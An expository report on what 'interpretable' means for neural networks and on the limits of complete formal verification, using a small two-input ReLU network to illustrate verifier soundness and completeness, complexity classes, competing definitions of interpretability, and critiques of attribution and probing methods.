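# Defining interpretability and the limits of complete verification in neural networks

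## The two problems and one small network

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. It contains many constants, called weights, which a training procedure has tuned on examples. Anyone who has the weights can follow the arithmetic, since each step is simple, but the people who build a network often cannot explain why it gives a particular output or predict what it will do on an input nobody has tried. Researchers in two fields work on these problems. Those in interpretability study what it would take for a person to understand a network, while those in formal verification study what one can prove about its outputs over a whole range of inputs, most of which nobody will test.

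Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues complain in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) that the field of interpretability has never agreed on what "interpretable" means. Verification has precise goals, but they are hard to reach on networks of useful size. A network small enough to work through by hand can introduce both problems.

### A network with two inputs

In a feedforward network, data pass through a fixed sequence of layers from input to output. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of verification methods, concentrate on networks where that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The running example is a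 network of this kind with two inputs, each between -1 and 1:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)

It has two hidden units, a "sum unit" that computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and a "difference unit" that computes ReLU(x1 - x2), and the output adds them. Each unit is either on (its ReLU passes a positive number through) or off (its ReLU returns zero), so g consists of four linear pieces:

- Where x1 ≥ |x2|, both units are on and g = 2·x1.
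- Where x2 ≥ |x1|, only the sum unit is on and g = x1 + x2.
- Where x2 ≤ -|x1|, only the difference unit is on and g = x1 - x2.
- Where x1 ≤ -|x2|, both units are off and g = 0.

Neither input exceeds 1 in absolute value, so none of the four formulas can exceed 2. The maximum of g is exactly 2, which it reaches at (1, 0) and everywhere else on the edge where x1 = 1. The claim to keep in mind is that g never exceeds 2.75 on the square. This weaker claim is also true, but some standard methods fail to prove it.

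The other question is what it would mean to understand g. Suppose someone studies the network and concludes that it doubles x1 when x1 is positive and otherwise returns zero. They test this account at the centre of the square and at all four corners, and it is right each time. It is also right at every point where x2 = 0. But at (0, 1) the network returns 1 and the account predicts 0. Working through the four pieces shows that the account is correct wherever |x2| ≤ |x1|, which is exactly half the area of the square, and off by |x2| - |x1| everywhere else.

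Whether this person understands g depends on how we define interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, so they would call g partially interpretable to someone whose predictions match it on only some inputs. A stricter standard would count the person's account of g as false. Either way, the five test points did not reveal the problem.

### What a verifier answers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a network meets a specification, which states precisely which inputs are considered and which outputs are allowed for them. Liu and colleagues write the specification as the implication that if x is in the set X, then f(x) is in the set Y. For the claim about g, X is the square and Y is every number up to 2.75. In image classification, a typical X contains every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and Y contains the outputs that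 give the photograph's correct label the highest score.

A verifier can return one of three answers:

- **Holds.** Every input in X gives an output in Y.
- **Violated.** Some input in X gives an output outside Y, and the verifier normally supplies one as a counterexample. For the false claim that g never exceeds 1.5, it could supply (1, 0).
- **Unknown.** The verifier has reached no conclusion.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. VeRAPAk, a verifier analysed in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), evaluates each candidate counterexample on the actual network before accepting it. No check this simple can confirm an answer of "holds", because that answer covers infinitely many inputs.

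Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest values each quantity could take, returns "unknown" for the claim about g. Both x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 lie between -2 and 2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4. Since 2.75 falls inside that range, the method can neither prove the claim nor refute it. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two hidden units share their inputs. For g to reach 4, both units would have to reach 2 together, which would require x2 to be 1 and -1 at once.

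Three terms describe how reliable a verifier is. It is *sound* if it returns "holds" only when the property being checked holds. It is *complete* if it answers every question in its class (say, all questions about ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs) in finite time, without ever returning "unknown". It is *terminating* if it always stops after finitely many steps, whatever it returns.

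A program can have some of these properties without the others. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound and terminates, but it is useless. A program that tries random points of the square until it finds a violation will never give a wrong answer about g, but on the 2.75 claim it will never stop. VeRAPAk, a more realistic example, cuts the input region into pieces and cuts a piece again whenever its engines return "unknown" on it. Its termination proof considers the worst case, in which the engines always return "unknown", and shows that the program still halts once it has used up its computational budget. The program can therefore terminate without reaching a definite answer.

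### Authors disagree about "complete"

Papers define completeness and soundness in similar ways, but the differences affect how to read their claims. Liu and colleagues require a complete solver never to return "unknown" and never to return "violated" wrongly, and they treat termination as a separate condition. Their introduction uses a looser definition, in which a complete algorithm correctly recognises every property that holds. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, include termination in completeness, so a complete algorithm must produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. They rule out false alarms under soundness instead, requiring a sound algorithm to produce only genuine counterexamples.

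Some methods compute a set that is sure to contain all possible outputs and return "violated" if that set extends outside Y. For g, the interval bound gives the set from 0 to 4, so such a method would return "violated" for the 2.75 claim, even though the claim is true. The method is still sound, though incomplete, by the definitions of Liu and colleagues. By those of Boetius and colleagues, it would not be sound if it presented that answer as a counterexample.

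Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. They note that a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete in this sense, because a true property has no counterexamples to find. The program is also unsound, because it may miss a counterexample that exists. A stronger sense is more useful here, so from this point a complete verifier is one that settles both true and false claims. If it is also sound and makes no false alarms, it always gives the right answer.

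A verifier with a sound design can still give wrong answers because of bugs in its code. These bugs are hard to detect from the verifier's answers alone, because nobody may know the right answer to a difficult problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems that avoids this difficulty. Every problem in it has a counterexample, and its designers hid some of these from the usual search methods. A verifier that returns "holds" on any of the problems probably has a bug.

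### Two other things that "complete" can mean

People also call an explanation complete when it captures all the information relevant to an output. Barbiero and colleagues make this precise with what they call a lossless latent space, which has far fewer variables than there are inputs but carries about as much information about the output. The network g is too small to show this compression, but it can show how an explanation loses information. The four pieces depend only on x1 and |x2|, so an explanation that uses both quantities is complete in this sense. An explanation that uses only x1 loses information, because at x1 = 0 the output can be anything from 0 to 1.

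A specification can also be complete, meaning that it covers everything that matters. The 2.75 claim covers only the square, so even a perfect proof of it gives no protection at (1.5, 0), just outside, where g is 3. Boetius and colleagues discuss a less artificial case called dependency fairness, which requires a classifier to treat two people alike if they differ only in a protected attribute such as gender or race. A developer can satisfy this requirement trivially by withholding that attribute from the classifier, but Boetius and colleagues note that doing so is not enough for fairness and can even harm it. A complete verifier would correctly return "holds" for such a classifier, even though its decisions could still be unfair.

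Verifier completeness does not affect either of these. To keep these meanings distinct, this report uses "complete" only for verifiers and "lossless" for explanations, and describes specifications in plain words.

### Four classes of difficulty

Complexity theory can describe how much work a complete verifier must do. It sorts yes-or-no questions into classes by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. Four of these classes come up repeatedly.

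**P** contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One example is whether a network's output exceeds 2.75, given its weights and a single input. Running the network once, through a series of multiplications and additions, answers this.

**NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a method of finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. In the formal version, the size of the group is part of the question and can grow. Problems like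 this one are NP-complete. "Complete" has a different meaning here, namely that the problems are in NP and that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, including packing disks into a square and certain questions about Super Mario Brothers (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book*).

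**coNP** is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is the problem of whether a given ReLU network's output stays at or below a given threshold for every input in a box. If it doesn't, a single input that pushes the output above the threshold proves it. If it does, there may be no comparably short proof. Deciding whether an input exceeds the threshold somewhere in the box is NP-complete.

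**Sigma-2-p** is above both. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the class of problems that could be solved in NP with an oracle that answers NP questions instantly. These problems typically have the form "is there a choice that works whatever else happens?" The paper gives the example of a journal whose software rejects a submission because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two features are a *sufficient reason* for the rejection if, once they are fixed, no other feature can change the verdict. To find out whether a sufficient reason with at most two features exists, someone can propose a pair, but checking it means ruling out an exception among all the submissions that share those features. For ReLU networks, that check is already coNP-complete. The paper proves that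 deciding whether a sufficient reason exists within a given size limit is Sigma-2-p-complete for these networks.

Almost everyone in the field believes that these classes differ, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it. If P equalled NP, all four would be the same. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explain why the recent proof of an algebraic counterpart does not settle whether P equals NP.

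Another result from 2026 did change what one can say about NP-complete problems. Older texts often describe them as needing exponential time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. For 3-SAT, exponential time means 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, report an OpenAI algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the older description is wrong. The practical benefit is small, and they add that the algorithm offers no improvement for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman, where the best methods still take roughly 2^n time.

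P and NP classify problems by their hardest cases, so individual questions can still be easy to answer. Deciding the 2.75 claim, for example, took four lines of algebra. Fortnow and Gasarch observe that P could differ from NP while existing solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about. If P and NP do differ, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network.

### Where the two problems meet

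Most formal definitions of interpretability require an explanation to agree with the network on every input in a stated range. Testing whether a network meets such a definition therefore requires the kind of guarantee a complete verifier would provide.

Barbiero and colleagues call a network interpretable to a user if, after a translation into the user's terms, the user's own reasoning gives the network's answer for every input. They warn that checking this on a sample does not guarantee that it holds for unseen inputs. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) keeps the same condition. A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the network's answer whatever values the remaining features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) studies sets of features that are sufficient for every input, and proves that checking whether a set has this property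 is coNP-complete for neural networks.

*FAME* (2026) develops a method for producing such explanations. It uses a verifier to check directly whether any permitted change to the other features alters the prediction. If the verifier's bounds are loose, as the interval arithmetic bounds were for g, the result may be inconclusive even when the explanation is valid.

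## Why there is no accepted definition of interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning" and set out to propose narrower meanings. Formal definitions are still rare. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models, published at three large conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve, while 77% proposed a new method. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched their own on 88% of a sample of 25 questions. The 12% error rate is about as large as the 11% figure, so the true share could be quite different, but the model would have to have made many more mistakes for formal definitions to be common.

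### The informal definitions

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information extracted from a trained model, such as a caption for its decision or a similar example from the training data. The strictest form of transparency requires that a person can work through the model's whole calculation for an input in a reasonable time. A weaker form requires only that each part, down to the individual inputs and weights, has an intuitive meaning. Post-hoc explanation doesn't require transparency, since people can explain their decisions afterwards even though nobody can trace those decisions through their brains.

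In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition depends on the vocabulary of the explanation and whether people understand it. They acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive" and propose to work towards one using data about how people use explanations.

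The year before, Been Kim, with Khanna and Koyejo, had defined interpretability differently, as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result. Tim Miller, in a 2019 survey of social-science research on explanation, defined it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* groups these two definitions together and formalises the ability to predict as a condition called inference equivariance. But a person can predict something without knowing its cause, as when someone uses a timetable to predict when a bus will come without knowing why it comes then.

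In 2019, Murdoch and colleagues defined interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that are in the data or that the model has learned. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. Under this definition, the audience does not have to be able to predict the model's outputs or follow its calculation, as long as they learn something they can use.

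The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that much of the confusion comes from treating explanation and interpretation as the same thing. A network's weights and input already explain its output, as laws and starting conditions explain a physical event, however long that explanation is. A person interprets an explanation by turning it into one that is easier to understand. So every network is explainable, and the remaining questions are how far a person can simplify the explanation and how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

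### Four hard cases

These definitions agree on easy examples. The small network g is interpretable by any of them, at least to a reader who can add and multiply. They disagree on the following:

- A linear model with a million features, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.
- A shallow decision tree over single pixels, which classifies a photograph by asking at most three questions, such as whether the pixel in row 14, column 9 is darker than some threshold.
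- A full lookup table, which lists the output for every possible input.
- An account of a network that is correct for every input but that only one expert in the world can follow.

Lipton discusses linear models, and *Actionable Interpretability* discusses trees over pixels. Most of the other verdicts below are inferences from the wording of each definition.

| Test | Million-feature linear model | Pixel tree | Lookup table | One-expert account |
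|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work through the whole calculation (Lipton) | No | Yes | Yes, for any one input | Only the expert |
| Understandable terms (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | If the features are familiar | No | If the inputs are familiar | Unclear |
| Predict the result (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo) | No | Yes | Yes | Only the expert |
| Understand the cause (Miller) | Partly, from the largest terms | Yes, within the model | No | Only the expert |
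| Relevant knowledge (Murdoch and colleagues) | Often | Rarely | Little | If the expert is the audience |

At two seconds per feature, a person working without sleep would need 23 days to calculate one output of the linear model. Yet each weight is simply the amount the output changes when its feature goes up by one. To find out whether the model penalises people from a certain postcode, a researcher only has to read one number. Lipton uses models like this to question the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

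The pixel tree has the opposite strengths. Its output is easy to predict, but few people could say how the darkness of one pixel relates to whether the photograph shows a cat. *Actionable Interpretability* excludes such trees because single pixels do not correspond to concepts that people use. A single pixel can sometimes be informative, though. If the tree classifies X-rays and the pixel lies where one hospital prints its label, an engineer who reads the tree can learn that it may be relying on the label.

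A person with the lookup table can predict every output and still have no idea what the outputs have in common. The table is also enormous for all but the smallest problems. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels it has 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. (*Actionable Interpretability* puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, but estimates of that number are near 10^80, which would take an image of about 17 by 17 pixels.)

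The word "human" in Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition is ambiguous. The definition could require that at least one person, such as an expert, understands the terms, that most people do, or that the person affected by the decision does. An engineer might accept the first reading, but a patient who wants to know why a model turned down their treatment would not.

### Why the verdicts differ

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between users. *Actionable Interpretability* gives an example of a model that is interpretable to a researcher but not to a student. The model has two switches as inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and it is likely to answer "yes" when exactly one of them is on. In a simplified version, its score for "yes" is a when one switch is on, and 0 when both or neither are. The student can only think in weighted sums, so he has to give each switch a weight of a, and he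 expects a score of 2a instead of 0 when both are on. The researcher can also think in terms of max(0, x1 + x2 - 1), which is 1 only when both switches are on. She subtracts 2a times that quantity from the weighted sum and matches the model exactly.

People also want explanations for different tasks. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, letting them choose several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust in the model, and 18 to debug it, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. These goals can conflict, since an explanation that exposes a model's worst mistakes helps with debugging but reduces trust. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 26 still found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can get some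 use out of explanations without agreeing on what makes one good.

A third source of disagreement is what the explanation is about. It may concern a single prediction, the model's behaviour as a whole, or the mechanism inside. Consider another network with the same two inputs as g:

k(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1) + ReLU(x1 - x2 + 2) - 2

When both inputs lie between -1 and 1, k and g always return the same output, so anyone who can predict g can predict k. But k has three hidden units and g has two, so a correct description of how g works is wrong about k. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces, which must be causal, mechanistic and falsifiable. An account that only reproduces the outputs of k would not meet that standard. Even among accounts of the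 mechanism, more than one may fit the same evidence.

Finally, people want explanations to have conflicting properties. The account of g as "double x1 if it is positive, otherwise zero" is short but wrong on half the square, while the four-piece account is right everywhere but longer. A user can see this tradeoff and choose. A less obvious conflict affects feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input feature for its part in a particular output.

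Popular attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy a condition that attribution researchers call "completeness", which means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on some baseline, such as an all-black image. Suppose one network with a single input computes ReLU(x), and another computes 3·ReLU(x) - 4·ReLU(x - 0.25), which climbs to 0.75 at x = 0.25 and then falls. Both return 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the baseline is x = 0, the only feature must get a score of 0.5 in both networks, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell which network they have, even though a small increase in x from 0.5 raises the first network's output and lowers the second's.

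In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a general result of this kind. It covers methods that satisfy the adding-up condition and are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The class of models must also be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for questions such as how the output responds to a change in a feature, or whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore. Such questions may still be easy to answer without the scores. In the example, it is enough to run both networks at x = 0.6, where one returns 0.6 and the other 0.4. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, summarises the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution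 method has all the properties one would intuitively want across broad classes of models.

Two attribution methods can also contradict each other without either being wrong. A method that reports the slope at x = 0.5 gives the second network a score of -1, while one that obeys the adding-up condition gives 0.5. In 2022 Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They interviewed data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement, then compared six methods on four real-world datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. When asked how they would resolve such disagreements, many data scientists relied on ad hoc rules of thumb. This is unsurprising, because choosing between a slope and a share of the output requires knowing what question the explanation should answer.

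### Could there ever be a universal definition?

Murphy (2023), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, a textbook to which both Doshi-Velez and Kim contributed, takes the view that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. As *Actionable Interpretability* presents the case for this view, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Most researchers define interpretability informally.
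2. They have produced long lists of desirable properties, such as simplicity, stability and modularity, and have not converged on common principles.
3. Whether a model is interpretable depends on who is using it and for what task.
4. A definition whose verdicts depend on the user and the task is not universal.
5. Therefore no universal mathematical definition exists, and none ever will.

The paper does not spell out step 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

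The first two steps describe the field so far, so they can't support a claim about what will never happen. Mathematicians used limits for well over a century before anyone defined them exactly. Step 3 is much stronger, and the case of the student and the researcher supports it. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4, which looks false. Whether 12 is divisible depends on the divisor, but "divisible by n" still has a universal definition.

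*Actionable Interpretability* similarly proposes a definition that is relative to a user, with four conditions. The user must be able to predict the model's outputs. The model must keep only the information that matters for the task. Its variables must have the same meanings as the user's own concepts. And it must have a form the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum. All but the second condition refer to a particular user, so the same model can meet the definition for one user and fail it for another.

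I think it is fair to call this a successful reply to the word "never".

Barbiero and colleagues show that a definition of interpretability can depend on the user and still be mathematical. They give weaker support for this particular definition, because much of the difficulty remains in describing the user. The paper assumes that the set of models a user can reason about is given. Someone who can reason about weighted sums might manage ten terms but not a million, and the definition doesn't supply the cut-off, which has to be found by studying people. If the user is unrestricted, the definition excludes nothing, since we can always imagine a user who reasons exactly as the network does. Barbiero and colleagues accept this and write that any function is interpretable in principle.

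The reply also deals with tasks less well than it deals with users. The paper argues that its references to a user cover both, but in its formal setup the task is mainly the quantity that the model predicts. A bank's auditor and a rejected applicant may look at the same model and the same prediction, but the auditor wants to know whether the model uses race, and the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. A definition that covers both cases would need another variable for the question each person is asking.

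The paper hypothesises that its four conditions are sufficient. It considers the objection that they may leave something out, given that researchers have no agreed way to formalise even a word like "simple", and responds that others can add or refine conditions later. That response is reasonable, but Murphy's claim still holds for now.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

Without an agreed standard, researchers may accept an explanation because it looks plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for those that would appear to respond by chance.

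The paper collects similar findings from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing:

- Heat maps that mark the pixels behind a decision can still look plausible after researchers randomise the weights.
- Probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property such as part of speech from a network's internal activations, can reach high accuracy on random networks.
- Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, find features that seem interpretable.
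- Searches for circuits, and for simpler causal models that match a network's internal steps, also return explanations.

The obvious remedy is to run the same method on random copies of the network and see whether the real one scores better. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

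The paper tries this on probes. In one experiment, the probes had to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, not whether they contain the information. Much of the information is already present in the numbers that represent each word, and it is preserved through random layers.

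A third experiment, which had a more positive result, used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The numbers representing the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This is some evidence that the model builds up a representation of space, though comparing the probes with random guessing would have made the evidence look much stronger than it is.

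Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges, and its larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer and how often each comes up, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

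L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question drawn at random and D measures the gap between the two answers. The researcher estimates L from a finite sample and reports the uncertainty. If several explanations do equally well, they should report all of them.

The account of g as "double x1 if it is positive, otherwise zero" illustrates this. Suppose the questions are what g outputs at random points of the square, and D is the absolute error. The average error is exactly 1/6. A sample of 100 points would usually estimate it to within about 0.05, which is close enough to show that the account is flawed. But if the questions cover only points where x2 = 0, the average error is zero and the account looks perfect. An average can also hide large errors, such as this account's error of 1 at (0, 1).

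This approach makes disagreements easier to see, since two researchers who reach different verdicts can check whether they asked the same questions. It doesn't specify which questions they should ask. The paper accepts that a researcher could choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, and requires only that they disclose the choice. It also leaves out studies of what people understand, so an explanation could have an average error of zero even if only one expert can follow it.

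## Defining interpretability by what a user can predict

The idea that a model is interpretable if a person can predict it fits into a single equation. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) introduces the equation with a story about Donald Duck, who is cold and has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a numerical display. When Donald turns the wheel to 6, the display shows 1 and he sweats. At position 4, the display shows 2 and he is comfortable. He can now predict the thermostat in his own terms, because he has learned that a middle position means medium heat and medium heat means comfort. He doesn't know how the device works, but he can reach the same answer in two ways. He can run the thermostat and translate its display into comfort, or he can translate the wheel position into heat and infer from that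 whether he will be comfortable.

### The square of maps

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues turn this into a definition with four maps. The model m takes inputs to outputs, and the user's mental model h does the same for the user's own versions of those inputs and outputs. A translation τ_X takes the model's inputs into the user's terms, and τ_Y does this for the outputs. The model is interpretable to the user if

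τ_Y(m(x)) = h(τ_X(x)) for every input x.

The left side is the model's prediction, translated by the user, and the right side is what the user predicts after translating the model's input. The condition that the two must always match is called *inference equivariance*.

Suppose a user of the network g thinks in the same variables as the network, so that neither translation changes anything, and predicts 2·max(0, x1). The two routes agree on only half the square, so g is partially interpretable to this user. With a coarser translation that only records whether the output is zero or positive, the same mental model is right on three quarters of the square. It is still wrong at (-0.5, 1), where g returns 0.5 and the user predicts zero.

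Whether a user can predict g also depends on the input translation. A user who receives x1 and |x2| has enough information to predict g, but one who receives only x1 does not. For any fixed translations, a suitable h exists exactly when any two inputs that look the same to the user have outputs that also look the same to the user.

The equation can also be too easy to satisfy. If τ_Y translates every output as "a number", the user's predictions are always correct. A user may also predict a model well because they know the right answer, without understanding the model. By this definition, a network that adds two numbers without error is interpretable to anyone who can add, however its layers compute the sum.

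Many explanation methods put a simpler surrogate model between the network and the user. We then have to check both that the surrogate matches the network and that the user can predict the surrogate. If each holds on 90% of inputs, the user is only guaranteed to be right about the network on 80%, because the two kinds of error may occur on different inputs.

One way to check the equation is to list every input and compare the two sides, but each extra yes-or-no input doubles the length of the list. For 10 by 10 black-and-white images, the list has 2^100 rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. For g, the list would be infinite, because its inputs are continuous. Sampling takes far fewer checks but supports a weaker claim than the definition makes. A user who predicts the outputs for 300 random inputs without a mistake can be 95% confident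 of being wrong on at most about 1% of inputs drawn in the same way.

### Four conditions

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, a position paper from largely the same group, keeps the equation and adds three conditions. Each addresses a problem the equation leaves open: the table is too long, some translations lose or change meaning, and a user may predict a model without knowing how it behaves. The paper calls all four conditions symmetries because each requires some transformation to leave something important unchanged. It treats the model as a probability distribution P over outputs, given an input.

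The first condition is again inference equivariance, but the user can now choose from a class of mental models. It holds if at least one of them, P_h, satisfies τ_Y ∘ P = P_h ∘ τ_X, where ∘ means applying the map on the right first. The paper concludes that being able to predict a model is essential for interpretability but not enough.

*Information invariance* is meant to shorten the table. It asks for a compressed version Z of the input X that keeps everything relevant to the output Y:

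I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X), with H(Z) much smaller than H(X).

H is entropy, the average amount of information in a variable, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable carries about another. Suppose a network takes a 10 by 10 black-and-white image as input and outputs whether more than half of the pixels are black. The number of black pixels is a suitable Z. If all images are equally likely, the image contains 100 bits and the count only about 4.4, but the count determines the output. A table of the network's outputs therefore needs only 101 rows, one for each possible count, instead of 2^100, one for each possible image.

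The third condition, *concept-closure invariance*, specifies which translations preserve meaning. A concept here is a pair (T, M), where M is the set of all objects that satisfy every description in T, and T is the set of all descriptions that are true of every object in M. A translation preserves meaning if the new description applies to the same objects as the old one, so "black" may become "noir" but not "un". (The papers call such a translation "sound", which is unrelated to the soundness of a verifier.) The condition rules out translating every output as "a number", because that phrase also applies to other outputs.

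Correct predictions cannot show that a translation meets this condition. For example, a model might have two switches and answer "yes" when exactly one is on (the XOR function). A user who has "on" and "off" the wrong way round for both switches will still predict every answer, because exactly one switch is on whenever exactly one is off. Barbiero and colleagues describe a similar case and conclude that only extra information about what the variables mean can determine which translation is right.

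The last condition, *structural invariance*, requires the rule that leads from concepts to output to be of a kind the user can reason about. The formal version has a map F that takes each interpretable model to one of the user's mental models without changing the probabilities it assigns. The student and the researcher from the previous section illustrate it. In the full version of their example, the model says "yes" with probability

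σ(α(x1 + x2 - 2·x1·x2) + β),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) turns a score into a probability. The student's weighted sum still comes out 2α too high when both switches are on. If α = 4 and β = -2, he expects "yes" with probability 99.8% in that case, and the true figure is 12%. The researcher's extra term removes the excess, so the model meets this condition for her but not for him.

The group only hypothesized that these four conditions were sufficient, and has since revised the list. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions: the model's concepts must rise and fall with the user's, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the user must be able to handle the rule connecting the concepts to the output. The paper lists whether these conditions are exhaustive as an open problem.

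### What the bounded-verification theorem proves

The 2025 paper also contains a theorem about how much work it takes to check the definition. Suppose a task Y has D input features. The theorem states that one can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if there are K concepts C, with K < D, that meet three requirements:

- C is lossless, meaning that I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X).
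- Once C is known, no input feature says anything more about Y.
- The translation preserves the meaning of every concept and of the output.

The "if" half of the proof counts the table's rows. K yes-or-no concepts have 2^K combinations, which is fewer than 2^D, and nothing outside the concepts affects the output. The count is correct for yes-or-no concepts, but the theorem as stated also allows whole-number concepts, and for those it fails. Someone could number all 2^100 images and call the number a concept. This single concept is lossless, so K = 1, but the table is as long as before. The entropy requirement in *Actionable Interpretability* rules out such a concept, because the number carries as much information as the image.

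The "only if" half has a more serious problem, since it depends on the assumption that the only way to check a model is to fill in its table. For example, a model might read the 100 pixels as a binary number, adding 1 if the first is black, 2 if the second is, then 4, 8 and so on. Every pixel affects the output, so no smaller set of yes-or-no concepts is lossless. Yet if the model and the user's account of it are both weighted sums, the user can show that they agree on every image by checking just 101, the all-white image and each image with a single black pixel. The theorem is only about the length of tables, so it gives a good reason to expect compression to help but does not show that nothing else can.

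A lossless set of concepts also does not guarantee a short table. *The Standard Interpretable Model* reports experiments on small language models with 623 concepts, which would have about 10^187 combinations if each were either present or absent. That is far more than the 10^30 possible images in the earlier example. The structural condition, rather than compression, makes these models possible to analyse, because the step from concepts to the next word is linear and a researcher can read its weights.

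### Learning concepts, correcting them and asking "what if"

A user may want to do more than predict a model. *Actionable Interpretability* treats three further activities as Bayesian inversion, which means reasoning backwards from evidence to its cause. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying a prior, which describes what was plausible before the evidence, by the likelihood of the evidence.

The first activity is alignment, in which a model learns what people mean by a concept. The evidence consists of examples that people have labelled, and the unknowns are the parameters θ of the part of the model that detects the concept, so

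P(θ | labels) ∝ P(labels | inputs, θ) · P(θ).

The second is intervention, where a user changes a concept's value while the model is running. For example, a radiologist might tell a model that an X-ray shows a bone spur. The model's estimate is then the prior and the radiologist's statement is the evidence. The model could combine the two, but current practice is to overwrite its estimate, which is the special case where the prior has no weight.

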